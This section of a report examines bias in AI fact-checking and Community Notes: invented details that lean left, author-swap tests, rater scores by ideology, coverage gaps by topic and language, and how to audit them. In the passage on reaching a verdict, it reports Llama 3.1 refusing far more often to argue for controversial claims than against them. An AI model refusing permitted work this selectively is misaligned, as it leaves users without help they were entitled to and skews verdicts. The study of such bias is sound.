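Models sometimes add details that their sources don't contain. *Directional Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on questions about news articles and classified the invented material as left- or right-leaning. When the article came from a right-leaning source, 60% to 66% of the invented material with a clear leaning leaned left. Without a slant, the figure should be around 50% or lower. Such a slant could affect a label's wording even when its verdict is right. A tool that compares each sentence with its source, as the Community Writer does with screenshots, should remove some of the invented material.

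#### Reaching a verdict

Some systems have a model write the case for and against a claim before judging it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 refused to write passages supporting controversial claims much more often than passages arguing against them. A system built this way would have less evidence in favour of such claims and would be more likely to label them false. The political effect depends on whose claims the model refuses to support.

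#### Knowing who wrote the post

Researchers can test for unfair treatment more directly by showing a model the same claim twice and changing only the author, so that the claim can't explain any difference in the verdict.

AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, tested whether a poster's job affects how AI models rate a claim. They took 800 claims that PolitiFact had rated and wrote four versions of an invented poster for each. The poster might be a line cook in one version and an accountant in another, with every other detail the same. In October 2026 they sent the claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None was more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly more lenient towards such posters, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale.

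However, training can introduce this kind of bias. Two open models trained with a public recipe called Tülu-3 became more suspicious of posters with lower-status jobs, though by less than one percentage point. The recipe was responsible, since Llama 3.1 70B showed the effect after Tülu-3 training but not after Meta's own training.

The models did react to an author's record. When the profile mentioned two earlier posts rated false, they gave the new claim a higher probability of being false, by 1.3 to 7.0 points in the six models that used the 100-point scale. That may be sensible, since people who have posted falsehoods may well do so again. But if the earlier ratings were wrong, the models carry the mistake forward to the author's next post. A group that has received many wrong labels would then get even more.

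Other models do worse on this kind of test. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026) tested six models by changing only whether the speaker's job title was male, female or neutral. Between 5.8% and 23.6% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the change. In some models the flips followed no clear direction, so they look more like unreliability than prejudice, but five models had a statistically significant tilt in one direction. Llama 3.2 3B did worst, but it is a very small model that a platform would be unwise to use for labels.

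The equivalent test for political bias would change only the author's party. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) reports a similar test in which models rated the tone of statements, not their truth. The models rated the same statement more positive when it was attributed to a left-wing Austrian party and more negative when it was attributed to a right-wing one. A platform would need to repeat the test with true and false verdicts.

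A slant in automated labels would matter because readers tend to follow the verdict. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans, in which people updated their beliefs after talking to a chatbot whether or not its politics matched theirs, and even when its verdict was wrong or inconclusive.

### How raters on the left and right scored AI notes

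Ratings on X provide some evidence about whether AI notes seem slanted. Li and Bakker classed raters as left-leaning if they fell below −0.15 on the bridging algorithm's viewpoint scale, right-leaning if they fell above 0.15, and neutral otherwise. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of average scores, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful".

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Advantage of AI notes |
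|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Neutral and left-leaning raters clearly preferred AI notes, while right-leaning raters barely distinguished between the two. A second version of the model uses each rater's exact position, *v*, instead of three groups:

advantage of AI notes = 0.104 − 0.087*v* − 0.190*v*²

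The last term reduces the advantage equally at both extremes, and the middle term makes it fall faster on the right. The advantage is 0.100 at *v* = −0.5 and 0.013 at *v* = +0.5. It disappears at about −1.0 on the left and +0.55 on the right.

The ratings don't show that the AI notes were unfair to the right. Right-leaning raters may have less trust in Reuters and the BBC, which AI notes cited far more often than human notes did. They may dislike an AI label on a note. Or the AI notes may have corrected more right-wing posts, since users ask about those more often. The ratings do show that AI notes gain little extra support from the right, and the bridging algorithm usually requires support from the right before it shows a note on a divisive subject.

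### Topics and languages that get few labels

Meta's old US rule against fact-checking politicians' posts is a simple example of unequal coverage. A platform can apply its labels without error and still leave out an important group.

On X, the largest topic gap is in politics. People propose many notes on political posts, which made up about 35% of the posts in Renault and colleagues' data. But in the *Request a Note* data, political posts were less likely than others to receive a note after users asked for one, while posts about entertainment or finance were more likely to.

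The political notes that people do write also have more trouble winning raters' approval. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, reports much less ideological bias in ratings on non-political posts. According to R Street Institute, X's software also holds back a note if its early ratings split sharply by ideology. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, argue that the weakness comes from the system's design. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of notes by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, similarly finds that the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising subjects.

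The rumour that one update to the Los Angeles vote count had given Spencer Pratt no votes never got a visible note, though it was easy to disprove. The county's records contradicted it, and Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is struggling* points out that even a prosecutor aligned with Trump's movement called it false.

The false claims that one side defends most strongly are the least likely to get a visible note, so they are missing from both parties' note counts. Those counts can't show which party has more of these claims.

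Language gaps are harder to measure, partly because researchers often study only English. Renault and colleagues excluded all other languages, as did *Request a Note*. Of the 133,351 posts with at least five requests that *Request a Note* retrieved, 74% were in English. AI writers start from users' requests, so most of the posts they label are probably in English too.

In a small language community, few people read a misleading post, so it may never collect enough requests to reach the feeds that new AI writers use. If someone does write a note, too few raters may be able to read it. Claim matching across languages helps with rumours that travel between countries, but not with local rumours in places that have no fact-checkers.

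Labeling software can make more errors on some dialects of a language than on others. Magomere and colleagues found that matching got worse when they rewrote claims in Nigerian Pidgin, which suggests that software would miss more false posts by Pidgin speakers. Their readers would then see fewer warning labels.

A classifier that uses writing style could make the opposite mistake. If most of the reliable posts in its training data are in standard English, it may treat a dialect as a sign of misinformation and label reliable posts in that dialect more often. Language models may have a subtler version of the problem. AlDahoul and Zaki cite research that found training suppresses a model's overt stereotypes but leaves covert ones in place.

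### What an audit would need

A bias audit has to estimate the false positive rate and recall separately for each group. Auditors can do this with a complete list of labelled posts, a random sample of unlabelled posts, and judges from several political sides.

Auditors can use the labelled posts to check whether one group's sound posts get wrong labels more often. If people judged a sample of 400 labelled posts from each group, auditors could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points. In the earlier example, that is more than enough to distinguish software that is wrong on 21% of Group B's labels from software that is wrong on 80%. Auditors should then divide the estimated number of wrong labels by the number of sound posts in the group. If they compared only the shares of wrong labels, they would wrongly conclude that the fair software is biased against Group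 A.

Checking the unlabelled posts shows what the software missed, but it takes more work because misleading posts are rare among them. In Group A, only 10 of the 9,811 unlabelled posts are misleading, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one. Auditors can find more misleading posts with the same effort by sampling some posts more heavily, such as those the software scored just below its threshold, and then weighting the results to correct for this. If they judge every high-scoring post but only one in ten of the rest, each misleading post they find among the rest counts as ten. They can't skip the rest, because biased software would give low scores to the very posts they are looking for.

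Auditors could choose judges as in the study of Twitter suspensions, where professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the same material. They should hide the author's name and any existing label, and ask several people to judge each post independently. They should also publish the results for left-leaning and right-leaning judges separately. If both groups find more wrong labels on one party's posts, the finding is hard to dismiss as partisan. If the groups disagree, they differ over what counts as misleading, and better software won't settle that.

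If the software can see the author's profile, auditors should also run the same claim with different authors, as AlDahoul and Zaki did. They need to rerun some claims unchanged to learn how many verdicts flip by chance.

Outsiders can already do part of such an audit with X's public data, though they have to collect the unlabelled posts separately through X's developer interface. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* reports that neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data or algorithms, so an audit there would need the company's cooperation.

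Auditors also need judges who read each language, and separate results for each language. Suppose 90% of a platform's misleading posts are in English, where the software catches 80% of them, and the other 10% are in languages where it catches 20%. The software catches 74% overall, which looks respectable, but it misses four out of five misleading posts in every language except English.
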